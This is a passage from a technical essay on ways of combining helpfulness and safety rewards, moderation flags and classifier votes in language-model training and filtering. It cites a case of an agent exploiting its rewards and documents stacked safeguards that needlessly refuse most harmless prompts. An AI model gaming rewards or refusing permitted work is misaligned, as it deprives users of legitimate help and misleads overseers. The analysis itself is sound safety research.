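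Caps and vetoes can violate even weak efficiency. If the developer caps every score at 0.6, three scores of 0.6 tie with three scores of 0.9. The Qwen Team's cap of −10 on unsafe replies also makes many of them tie. A veto followed by the mean is efficient if at least one reply passes, because anything that dominates a passing reply also passes and has a higher mean. But if every reply fails and all failures count the same, a bad reply ties with a terrible one. Subtracting 1 from the mean of each failing reply would keep it below every passing reply and still rank the failures.

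A lexicographic rule compares replies on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. It is efficient, because a reply that dominates another is ahead on the first criterion where the two differ. It is also extreme. If safety comes first, a refusal with a safety score of 1.000 beats an excellent answer with 0.999. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses "lexicographic" more loosely, for a process in which a model must pass a safety threshold before the developer trains it for helpfulness. The helpfulness training can undo the safety gains unless the developer keeps enforcing the threshold.

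### OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety

OpenAI used a product of two scores to train GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Each response to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A serious violation has s = 0, so it gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. A borderline response with s = 0.5 keeps half its helpfulness score, so greater helpfulness can still offset some loss of safety in the middle of the scale.

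A safe but useless response also scores zero, the same as the serious violation. OpenAI's definition of helpfulness reduces this problem by counting "indirect" helpfulness, such as explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives, so a good refusal can score well above zero.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new method. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%. Scores from OpenAI's automated grader showed a small decline in safety on one group of prompts, malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

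GPT-5 also did better than the refusal-trained o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% carried moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these two models differ in many other ways, and even the matched pair differed in their example answers as well as their reward, so neither comparison isolates the effect of multiplying instead of adding.

### Making addition work like a logical AND

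Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule for reward models trained on comparisons:

1. For each criterion i, choose a reference response to the prompt, and call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this is σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref), where rᵢ and rᵢ,ref are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
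2. The aim is a policy that reweights the starting model towards good responses, giving each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) × P(good)^(1/β).
3. Training on a score u with a KL penalty of size β gives a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(u/β). The two match if u = log P(good).
4. With several criteria, the aim is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add up: u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref).

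The result is the product rule applied to probabilities, written as a sum. It is strictly increasing, so it selects an efficient response. Subtracting the reference reward also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's rewards.

Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both criteria, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Measured relative to the reference, each response's raw rewards total 4.39, so training on the raw sum favours neither. The first response has an 81% chance of being good on both criteria and the second about 45%, so with β = 1 the transformed rewards favour the first by a factor of 1.8.

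The transform also limits how much one criterion can make up for another. A response that just matches both references has a 25% chance of being good on both, so it beats a response that is perfect on the first criterion but has less than a 25% chance of being good on the second. Far below the references, though, the transform is almost a straight line, so the rule is close to an ordinary sum for responses that are bad on every criterion. For example, a response 6 points short on both criteria gets −12.0, and one that is 10 points short on one and 2 on the other gets −12.1.

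Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the criteria are independent, which is a strong assumption. If a response has a 60% chance of being good on each of two criteria, multiplying gives it a 36% chance of being good on both. But if the reward models for the two criteria measure the same thing, multiplying counts it twice, and the right figure is 60%.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared their rule for combining transformed rewards with weighted sums, trying nine weights and reporting the best. A response won if a larger evaluator model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. Their rule won more often at every level of drift from the starting model. It also won more often when the researchers skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses, which separates the effect of the rule from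 the difficulties of training. However, this definition of a win suits their rule, which was designed to favor responses that do well on both criteria.

The choice of reference responses now sets the trade-off between criteria, as the choice of weights did before. A lower reference is easier to beat, so training moves on to the other criterion sooner. Wang and colleagues used the starting model's median for both criteria when sampling, but raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for training.

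### A transform from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value goods. A loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone starving and very little to someone with a full larder. Their transform treats a reward r in a similar way, with a threshold τ for what is satisfactory:

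- Below τ, the transformed reward is β(r − τ), where β is now a penalty factor, not the size of the KL penalty.
- Above τ, it is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1. A larger γ makes further gains count for less.

The transform is strictly increasing, so the response with the highest sum of transformed rewards is still efficient. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied it only to harmlessness, with τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1. With these values, raising the harmlessness reward from −3 to 0 adds 6 points to the transformed reward, while raising it from 0 to 3 adds 1.4.

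They trained Gemma 2B with this reward and compared it with a version trained on the plain sum. The judge was another model, Gemma 2 27B, according to Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) in a workshop version with the same title. The headline result is a 75% win rate on harmlessness, but this leaves out ties, which were 55% of comparisons. With the ties put back, the results against the plain sum are:

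| Version | Harmlessness: won / lost / tied | Helpfulness: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Full transform | 34% / 11% / 55% | 42% / 39% / 19% |
| Flattening above the threshold only | 16% / 2% / 82% | 4% / 51% / 45% |
| Double penalty below the threshold only | 31% / 17% / 52% | 50% / 34% / 16% |

Flattening only the top of the scale made the model evasive. Most of the benefit seems to come from doubling the penalty for low harmlessness scores. Doubling the penalty alone made the model a little less harmless than the full transform did, but more helpful. Its average win rate over the two criteria, counting ties as half a win, was slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.565. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their transform only with an equal-weight sum, so a sum with more weight on harmlessness might have done as well.

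The two papers disagree about thresholds. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one threshold for all prompts, which they consider more scalable than a reference for each prompt. Wang and colleagues object that a fixed threshold is meaningless when the additive constant in the rewards can differ from prompt to prompt. In their helpfulness experiment, applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of 0 gave worse results than the raw reward. Their objection is sound for rewards trained only on comparisons, but a fixed threshold makes sense if the training data establish where zero should be.

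### Limits on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which of two responses was more harmful and whether each was safe. They trained a cost model on both answers and used the safety labels to fix its zero point, so that a cost above 0 means harmful. A separate reward model scored helpfulness. They then trained the policy to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit.

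The method turns the limit into a penalty, using a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier. Training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit),

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises. When it is below, λ falls, but never below 0.

If the process settles, the policy maximises a weighted sum with λ as the weight on cost. The developer has chosen a limit instead of a weight, as in Tian and Feng's method for classifiers. The solution is efficient if λ is positive. But if the policy meets the limit easily, λ drops to 0, and nothing favours the less harmful of two equally helpful policies. In the same way, if the developer compares the three replies by maximising the first score and requiring at least 0.5 on the other two scores, X fails the requirement and Y and Z tie.

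Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B this way for three rounds, and harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier can't explain the whole drop, because each round also used new data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had tricked the model. A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high or low weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. Since λ is also a weight, the advantage must come from a value that the fixed weights missed or from adjusting λ during training.

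A limit on the average cost lets safe responses offset dangerous ones. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes this "expected" constraint from the safety of a single response, whose own cost must be at most 0. Dai and colleagues had wanted to limit the cost of every response, but limited the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter limit.

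*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes one remedy, which subtracts λ × max(0, τ − safety score) from each response's helpfulness reward. Safety scores above the threshold τ then add nothing to the reward and can't offset a failure elsewhere, but the rule no longer distinguishes adequate safety from excellent safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

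For Llama 2, also in 2023, Meta used the safety reward model's score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any response whose safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. This rule isn't even weakly efficient. On an ordinary prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a response with scores of 0.06 and 0.16 is better on both but gets only 0.06. For ordinary prompts, a response with a safety score of 0.16 also gets the same reward as an equally helpful one with 0.99.

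### Vetoes and filters in recent training methods

Some methods from 2026 apply a veto or filter first and then trade off the remaining criteria. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. The five rewards include progress with the care task and changes in the patient's distress. The method ranks each conversation within its group on every reward, rescales the ranks to run from −1 to 1 and adds them up to get the advantage. If a safety judge finds a serious violation, such as the caregiver allowing something dangerous, the advantage becomes −λ instead.

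Adding only the veto to GDPO cut the violation rate from 7.6% to 2.8%, but average caregiving quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Adding it to a version with the other two improvements cut violations from 6.8% to 2.1% and left quality at 0.82. A veto therefore needn't make a model less useful if the other rewards are informative enough.

Song and colleagues write that a violating conversation always gets a lower advantage than a clean one in the same group. This is guaranteed only if λ is above 5, because a clean conversation that comes last on all five rewards has an advantage of −5. All violations also get the same penalty, so training doesn't reward the model for making a dangerous conversation less dangerous unless it removes the violation altogether.

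*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) describes FATE, a method that uses filters to choose training examples for AI agents. When an agent fails a task, it proposes several corrected attempts, and a verifier scores them for security, usefulness, avoiding needless refusal and valid use of tools. FATE drops attempts that fall below a threshold on any of the last three. It then removes dominated attempts and scores the rest by a weighted sum minus a multiple of the largest weighted shortfall, which is close to the Chebyshev rule.

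The method sets thresholds on other objectives but not on security. These thresholds are meant to stop the agent from learning to refuse everything, which is the easiest way to look secure.

If all the weights are positive, the final score rises whenever any component score rises, so no other attempt dominates the top one, even without the step that removes dominated attempts. That step can only affect lower-ranked attempts, which matter when FATE keeps more than one per failure. In tests with Qwen3-8B, leaving out the selection of non-dominated attempts raised compliance with harmful requests from 12.5% to 20.3% and cut task success under attack from 39.2% to 33.2%. With every step in place, 54% of attacks still succeeded, down from 81.2% before training.

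A gate can also be too strict for a model to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that an agent stopped exploiting its rewards for good behaviour once it could earn them only by answering correctly. This works only if the agent gets some answers at least partly right. If its correctness score is nearly always zero, it almost never receives the other rewards. A safety gate would have the same problem with a model that almost never gives a safe answer.

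### When the average score hides the average harm

As with weights that change from prompt to prompt, a non-linear rule can pick an efficient reply every time and still produce a policy that is dominated on average. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each score is the chance that a reply does no harm of that type:

| Prompt | Reply | No self-harm caused | No fraud caused | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
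| First | One-sided | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First | Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Second | One-sided | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Second | Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A policy that maximises the average product gives the balanced reply both times and averages 0.55 on each criterion, while the one-sided replies would average 0.60. The chosen policy therefore causes each type of harm in 45% of conversations instead of 40%. Using the minimum or Wang and colleagues' rule leads to the same choice. Multiplying the averages, instead of averaging the products, would favour the one-sided replies, which would score 0.36 against 0.30 for the balanced reply.

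Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the developer wants fewer harms, which a sum measures, or more harmless conversations, which the product measures. In 100 conversations, the balanced replies cause 90 harms on average and the one-sided replies cause 80. But if the two harms are independent, about 30 conversations with balanced replies involve no harm, compared with 20 for the one-sided replies. The sum is the better guide if each harm means another person is hurt or defrauded.

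The product and the sum conflict less when harm is rare. If every chance of harm in the table were a tenth as large, the product would be 0.92 for the one-sided replies and 0.912 for the balanced ones, which would agree with the sum.

Non-linear rules are easier to justify when scores measure severity instead of probability. A score of 0.2 might then mean complete instructions for a scam, and 0.55 a vague hint. One set of complete instructions could do more damage than many hints, so a policy with worse average scores may do less damage overall. The developer can make this explicit by using the share of severely harmful replies as a criterion. If severe means a score below 0.5, the balanced policy dominates, because none of its replies are severe, while half of the one-sided policy's replies are severe for self-harm and the other half for fraud.

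Averages are especially misleading when severe failures are rare. One policy might score 0.99 in every conversation, while another scores 1.0 in 99 conversations out of 100 and 0.1 in the other. The second policy has the higher average score (0.991), but the first has the higher average log score. A developer who thinks the one bad conversation outweighs the tiny gains in the other 99 has good reason to prefer the first policy, despite its slightly lower average score.

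## What happens when classifiers' verdicts are combined by vote or by any single flag?

Many moderation systems score a message in several harm categories and flag it if any score passes that category's threshold. OpenAI's moderation service sets its overall flag to true if at least one category flag is true. Microsoft uses a similar rule in its Azure OpenAI service, which grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity and blocks a prompt or reply that exceeds the threshold for any risk category. The default threshold is medium for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Developers can change the threshold for each category or switch the category off, so the thresholds serve as trade-off weights.

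The detectors behind a single flag can differ a lot in quality. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under each category's precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Sexual content scores 0.95, illicit advice 0.75 and self-harm instructions 0.67, though part of the gap may come from how common each harm is in the test data. OpenAI advises developers to use the overall flag as a first pass and not to block content automatically, partly because a refusal that discusses the harm can be flagged. In the opening case, the guarded reply could be flagged for its list of scam warning signs.

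An any-flag rule can also pass a message that scores just below several thresholds. Suppose a message has a 40% chance of being fraud and, independently, a 40% chance of being self-harm content. If both thresholds are 50%, the message passes, although it has a 64% chance of being harmful in at least one of these ways. Group 3 in the five-group example passed for much the same reason, which is why the either-flags rule was dominated.

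### Error rates when mistakes are independent

Suppose a system has fourteen detectors, one per category, and flags a message if any of them does. Suppose also that each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If their mistakes are independent, a harmless message gets past all fourteen with probability 0.99¹⁴, or 86.9%, so the system flags 13.1% of harmless messages. For the system to flag only 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.07% of harmless messages, so it would miss more harmful ones.

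These extra false flags come with few extra catches, because each detector looks for a different harm. If the fraud detector misses 10% of fraud and each of the other thirteen detectors flags a fraud message 1% of the time by accident, the system still misses 8.8% of fraud. This calculation doesn't apply to *Llama Guard*, which covers 14 categories but gives a single verdict.

Things look better when several classifiers check for the same harm. Here are the error rates for three classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 5% of harmless ones, again with independent mistakes:

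| Rule | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 10% | 5% |
| Flag if any of the three flags | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Flag only if all three flag | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The majority vote improves on the single classifier without making either error rate worse. The any-flag rule misses less harmful content than the single classifier but wrongly flags more harmless content, and the all-flag rule does the reverse. None of the three rules is better than another on both error rates.

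A majority vote reduces the error rate only when each classifier's own error rate is below 50%. If each classifier errs with probability p, a majority of three errs with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is larger than p when p is above one half. Three classifiers that each miss 60% of harmful messages miss 64.8% by majority vote.

With more voters the effect gets stronger. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) relies on this in a defence against indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that a model processes. Its detectors examine different layers of one language model and vote. If each detector raises a false alarm with probability at most β, and an alarm needs a share q of the L votes, the chance of a false alarm is at most

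exp(−2L(q − β)²).

With 20 layers, β = 10% and a majority rule, the bound on the overall false-alarm rate is 0.17%. Each detector can therefore raise false alarms fairly often without causing many overall. But the bound assumes that errors in non-adjacent layers are nearly independent. If all the layers made the same errors, the overall false-alarm rate would stay at 10% regardless of the number of layers.

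### When the members make the same mistakes

For two classifiers, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the standard formula for the chance that both err on the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 5% of harmless ones. With independent errors, both miss a harmful message 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, so adding the second classifier to an any-flag rule removes less than half of the misses instead of nine-tenths.

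False flags instead become less common as correlation rises. The either-flags rule flags 9.75% of harmless messages if the false flags are independent and 7.4% if their correlation is 0.5, because more of them fall on the same messages. The rate for fourteen detectors, given above as 13.1%, could be anywhere from 1%, if they all flag the same harmless messages, to 14%, if no two ever flag the same one.

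Correlation also limits how accurate a majority vote can be, however many models vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models this with a shared factor that makes some questions harder for every model. Each model has a hidden score that combines this factor with its own noise, and it errs when the score is too low. If each model is right 90% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the majority vote's error rate levels off at 3.5% as the number of models grows. With just three independent models of the same accuracy, it is 2.8%.

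A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model taking part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to these shared errors, though equal votes would also let weaker models outvote the best one.

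Some evidence favours combining safety judges by vote. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) looked at clear cases where four judges changed their verdicts after a change that should have made no difference. For every pair of judges, the overlap was below 0.2, meaning that both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the items on which either did. The paper treats this as approximate independence, but whether that is right depends on how often the judges flip. Two independent judges would overlap by 0.2 if each flipped on a third of items, but by only 0.05 if each flipped on a tenth. The paper leaves testing a voting panel to future work.

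### When safeguards change each other's inputs

The formulas above assume that each member gives the same verdict in a group as it gives alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with seven safeguards around the chatbot Vicuna-7B:

- a classifier that judges prompts and replies
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activations
- two filters that look for unusual text
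- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- an "aggregator" that makes several slightly garbled copies of the prompt, runs the chatbot on each and takes a majority vote

They counted a harmless prompt as refused if a safeguard blocked it or the chatbot declined to answer. One test set had 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to harmful ones. The other had 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures needless refusals.

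| Share of harmless prompts refused | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Strictest safeguard alone | 39% | 86% |
| Refused with at least one safeguard, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Estimate if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

A developer who tested each safeguard alone and counted the prompts that at least one refused would expect the assembled stack to refuse 60% of the matched prompts. The stack actually refused 83%, including all of those prompts and 23 that no safeguard refused alone.

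Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to the two safeguards that do more than pass or block. The system prompt changes the chatbot's instructions, and the aggregator replaces the user's prompt with garbled copies. Together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes then run on activations that these changes have altered. The stack is therefore not an any-flag combination of seven fixed verdicts, and no formula for combining the separate refusal rates would have predicted its behaviour.

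The difference between 60% and 81% suggests that the safeguards tend to refuse the same prompts, but much of this overlap comes from the chatbot itself, which refuses 8% of the matched prompts with no safeguards. The independence estimate counts those refusals separately for each safeguard. Counting them once, and assuming that every safeguard leaves them in place, lowers the estimate from 81% to about 68%. The safeguards' own overlap then accounts for only about 8 points of the 21-point difference.

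Setting each threshold carefully in advance didn't prevent the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the probes and filters to block 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. With only the middle-layer probe, the chatbot refused 26% of the matched prompts, 18 points more than without it. These prompts are harder than everyday traffic because they resemble harmful requests, so the stack would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary messages. In a repeat of the experiment with Llama 2, a more cautious chatbot, the full stack refused every harmless prompt.

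### Panels of different models

If shared mistakes limit voting, a panel of different models should do better than copies of one model. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HeteroGuard*, using replies from each of five chatbots to 5,000 prompts. They tried all 20 possible panels of three drawn from six small models of different families, with each model judging only whether a reply was harmful. They compared these panels with a panel of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B and with Llama Guard 3 on its own. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the reference labels.

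The table gives the share of harmful replies missed, then the share of harmless replies flagged. For the mixed panels, each number is the median over the 20 combinations:

| Chatbot | Mixed panels | Three copies of Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56.4% / 3.5% | 50.4% / 5.4% | 68.4% / 6.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6% / 4.7% | 48.6% / 6.4% | 73.3% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 78.4% / 2.9% | 69.4% / 3.2% | 76.8% / 7.4% |
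| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% / 10.8% | 62.1% / 4.8% | 64.0% / 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8% / 12.9% | 63.4% / 4.8% | 86.8% / 0.6% |

The paper emphasises the gains in precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. Precision was higher with mixed panels than with the three copies on GLM-4-9B (52.5% versus 43.6%) and GLM-4-32B (28.7% versus 23.6%), but lower on Qwen3-14B (23.1% versus 32.8%).

Neither the typical mixed panel nor the three copies dominates the other on miss rate and false-flag rate for any of the five chatbots. On the GLM chatbots, the mixed panels flag less harmless content but miss more harm, and on the Qwen chatbots the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues argue that the GLM gains don't come merely from flagging less, but that explanation remains possible given the higher miss rates. Mixed panels do dominate Llama Guard 3 on both GLM chatbots.

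The GLM pattern is mathematically expected when weak judges vote. If each judge misses more than half of the harmful replies, making the judges' errors more independent lowers false flags and raises misses. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the mixed panels include different judges, some more sensitive than Llama 3.1 and some less.

A panel of different models can catch harm that copies of one model miss. In one example, phi-4 wrote a story with gendered taunting and humiliation, which the reference model labelled harmful. All three copies of Llama 3.1 passed the story, but a mixed panel flagged it because Qwen3-8B and a Gemma model outvoted Llama 3.1.

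The share of replies that were harmful rose with each additional vote to flag them, most sharply between one vote and two. Chen and colleagues suggest logging replies with one vote, sending those with two for closer review, and reserving the strictest measures for those that every classifier flags. They recommend the method for this kind of sorting but warn that it isn't a complete safeguard, because many harmful replies still get through.

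The reference labels are another weak point. Chen and colleagues compared 100 of them with a second large model's labels, and 99 matched. But only nine of the 100 replies were harmful according to either model, so the check is weak evidence of how reliably the labels identify harm. One of the six judges also belongs to the same family as the model that set the labels, which might make panels containing it look more accurate than they are.

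### Votes on reasons can contradict votes on verdicts

HeteroGuard's judges vote on a single question. Many policies have several conditions, and then the result can depend on whether the classifiers vote on each condition or on the verdict. Imagine a policy that flags a message only if it contains harmful content and has no legitimate purpose:

| Classifier | Harmful content? | No legitimate purpose? | Flag? |
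|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three classifiers find harmful content, and two find no legitimate purpose, so by majority both conditions hold and the policy requires a flag. But only classifier A would flag the message, so a majority vote on the verdicts would not flag it. Each classifier applies the policy correctly to its own answers, and the contradiction appears only when a developer combines the votes. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because a panel of judges can face it when a verdict depends on two findings.

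Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers if it treats all voters equally and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. In practice, the developer must either let the classifiers vote on each condition and derive the verdict from the results, or let them vote on the verdict directly and accept that the majority's votes on the conditions may not support it.

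When a policy requires both conditions, voting on each condition flags every message that voting on the verdict would flag, and sometimes more. If two of three classifiers would flag a message, each must have answered yes to both questions, so each condition also has a majority. Suppose each classifier answers each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Voting on the conditions then flags a message that meets both 80% of the time, while voting on the verdict flags it 70% of the time. For a message with harmful content and a legitimate purpose, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, the rates are 9.3% and 6.9%. Voting on the conditions therefore catches more violations but also wrongly flags more legitimate messages.

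The reverse happens when a policy flags a message for any one of several harms. Suppose one classifier flags a message as fraud, another flags it as self-harm content and a third passes it. A majority vote on the overall verdict flags the message, because two of the three classifiers flagged it, but a vote on each category passes it, because neither category has more than one vote. The developer could block the message but couldn't name a category that most classifiers flagged. This matters for services such as Microsoft's, which reports to the developer which category triggered the filter.

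### Averaging probabilities

Verdicts leave out how sure each classifier was. Averaging the classifiers' probabilities would use that information, but it can make the result miscalibrated. A classifier is calibrated if 30% of the messages it rates at 30% turn out to be harmful, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that differ from one another is never calibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight.

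Averaging classifiers' probabilities can give an estimate too close to 50%, because an average can't reflect how much their evidence adds up. Suppose half of all messages in a review queue are harmful, and two calibrated classifiers each rate every message at 80% or 20%. They rely on separate clues that are independent once one knows whether the message is harmful. If both rate a message at 80%, each clue multiplies the odds of harm by 4, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the true probability is 94%, while the average is 80%. If both rate it at 20%, the true probability is 6%, while the average is 20%.

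Recalibration corrects this by converting each average into the frequency observed at that value. Ranjan and Gneiting pass the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a smooth curve from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. With both parameters set to 3, the curve turns 80% into 94.2%, leaves 50% unchanged and turns 20% into 5.8%, which is almost exactly right for this example.

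The correction matters when a developer weighs the probability of harm against how bad each kind of error is, as in Tian and Feng's method. If a false flag is six times as bad as a missed harmful message, flagging is the better choice when the probability of harm is above 86%. A developer using the uncorrected average of 80% would let the message through, although its true probability of harm is 94%. But if the developer chooses a threshold by testing several and comparing their error rates, recalibration makes no difference, because the curve always rises and so keeps the messages in the same order.

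For the same reason, recalibration can't restore information lost in averaging. With the same kind of independent clues, a message with two ratings of 60% has a true probability of 69%, while a message with ratings of 95% and 25% has a true probability of 86%. Both pairs average 60%, so any correction applied to the average must treat the two messages alike, although a developer who kept both ratings could tell them apart.

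A correction can also go out of date. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, note that a curve fitted once corrects the average error over the whole sample, so it is wrong whenever the current error differs from that average. They let the curve change over time and tested it on forecasts of exchange rates and US inflation. Accuracy improved most when the original forecasts were badly calibrated. A classifier's errors can shift in the same way when scammers change tactics or a provider updates its model, though the study didn't cover moderation. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading its moderation model and that rules based on the category scores may need recalibrating.

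### Weighing estimated harms in one formula

A developer can also avoid voting altogether by estimating the possible harms and benefits and adding them up in an explicit formula. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, built a prompt classifier this way. For each prompt, a language model imagines that a chatbot complies. It lists who might be affected, what actions might harm or benefit them and what the effects would be. It also rates each effect's likelihood, extent and immediacy. The harmfulness score is

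Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy),

summed over all the listed effects. The factor γ discounts delayed effects and benefits, and benefits count as negative. The formula has 28 parameters, of which 16 are weights for types of harmful action such as self-harm, deception and economic harm. The researchers fitted them to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

Unlike an any-flag rule, this formula lets several moderate harms add up to a flag. The verdict also can't contradict the reasons, because the formula calculates it from the listed effects. A company that runs a service for children can raise the weight on child harm without retraining the language model.

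On public test sets, SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 score of 81.2. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, and 100 is perfect. The best specialised classifier in the comparison, WildGuard, scored 71.7, and GPT-4 scored 81.6. But WildGuard beat SafetyAnalyst on four of the six test sets, and SafetyAnalyst's higher average comes almost entirely from the largest set, SORRY-Bench. SafetyAnalyst is slow, taking 6.12 seconds per prompt compared with 0.22 for WildGuard, although running its two models in parallel would halve its time.

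Because the weights are visible, readers can see that some look odd. Defamation got the highest weight of any harmful action, above child harm and self-harm. A benefit counted for only 7.6% as much as a comparable harm, so offsetting one harm would take about 13 benefits. Low-likelihood effects got almost no weight, however severe. Few people would choose these values deliberately. Like other fitted weights, they reflect which features best predicted the labels in one dataset. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues suggest that those labels may have undervalued helpfulness.

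The score also depends on what the language model lists. The models that produced the training data named more than 10 affected parties per prompt on average, with several actions for each party and several effects for each action. If a list includes both "the user's family" and "the user's parents", the formula counts the same harm twice, and it ignores any harm that the model leaves out. The researchers asked 126 people to check the listed effects and ratings. These reviewers mostly found them plausible, but they disagreed often enough that different groups might want different weights.

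Li, Pyatkin and colleagues themselves caution that adding up harms and benefits won't ultimately be enough for safe decisions, because some values may have no common scale. Having a panel of classifiers vote on a single verdict doesn't solve this problem, because each classifier still compares the values in its own way, using weights that nobody can inspect or adjust.

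## Can one reward model be fitted to the pooled rankings of many?

A developer can also replace a panel with one new reward model. Several panel members, or several groups of annotators, rank the same responses, and the developer trains the new model on all their comparisons. Ordinary reward modelling works this way when annotators disagree. But the new model can rank one response above another even when every member or group ranked them in the opposite order.

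Ge and colleagues proved this in their linear social choice model, where each voter ranks responses by a weighted sum of their features and the developer must choose one set of weights from the rankings alone. Their voters are human annotators, but the model applies just as well to members with different trade-off weights, with criterion scores as the features.

### An example with four replies

Suppose four replies have these (invented) scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Two members count self-harm ten times as much as fraud, and a third does the reverse:

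| Reply | Protection against self-harm | Protection against fraud | Total for the two members | Total for the third member | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 10 | 50 | 150 | 510 | 0 |
| Reply 1, improved | 11 | 51 | 161 | 521 | −0.036 |
| Reply 2 | 20 | 40 | 240 | 420 | 0.38 |
| Reply 3 | 90 | 30 | 930 | 390 | 0.84 |

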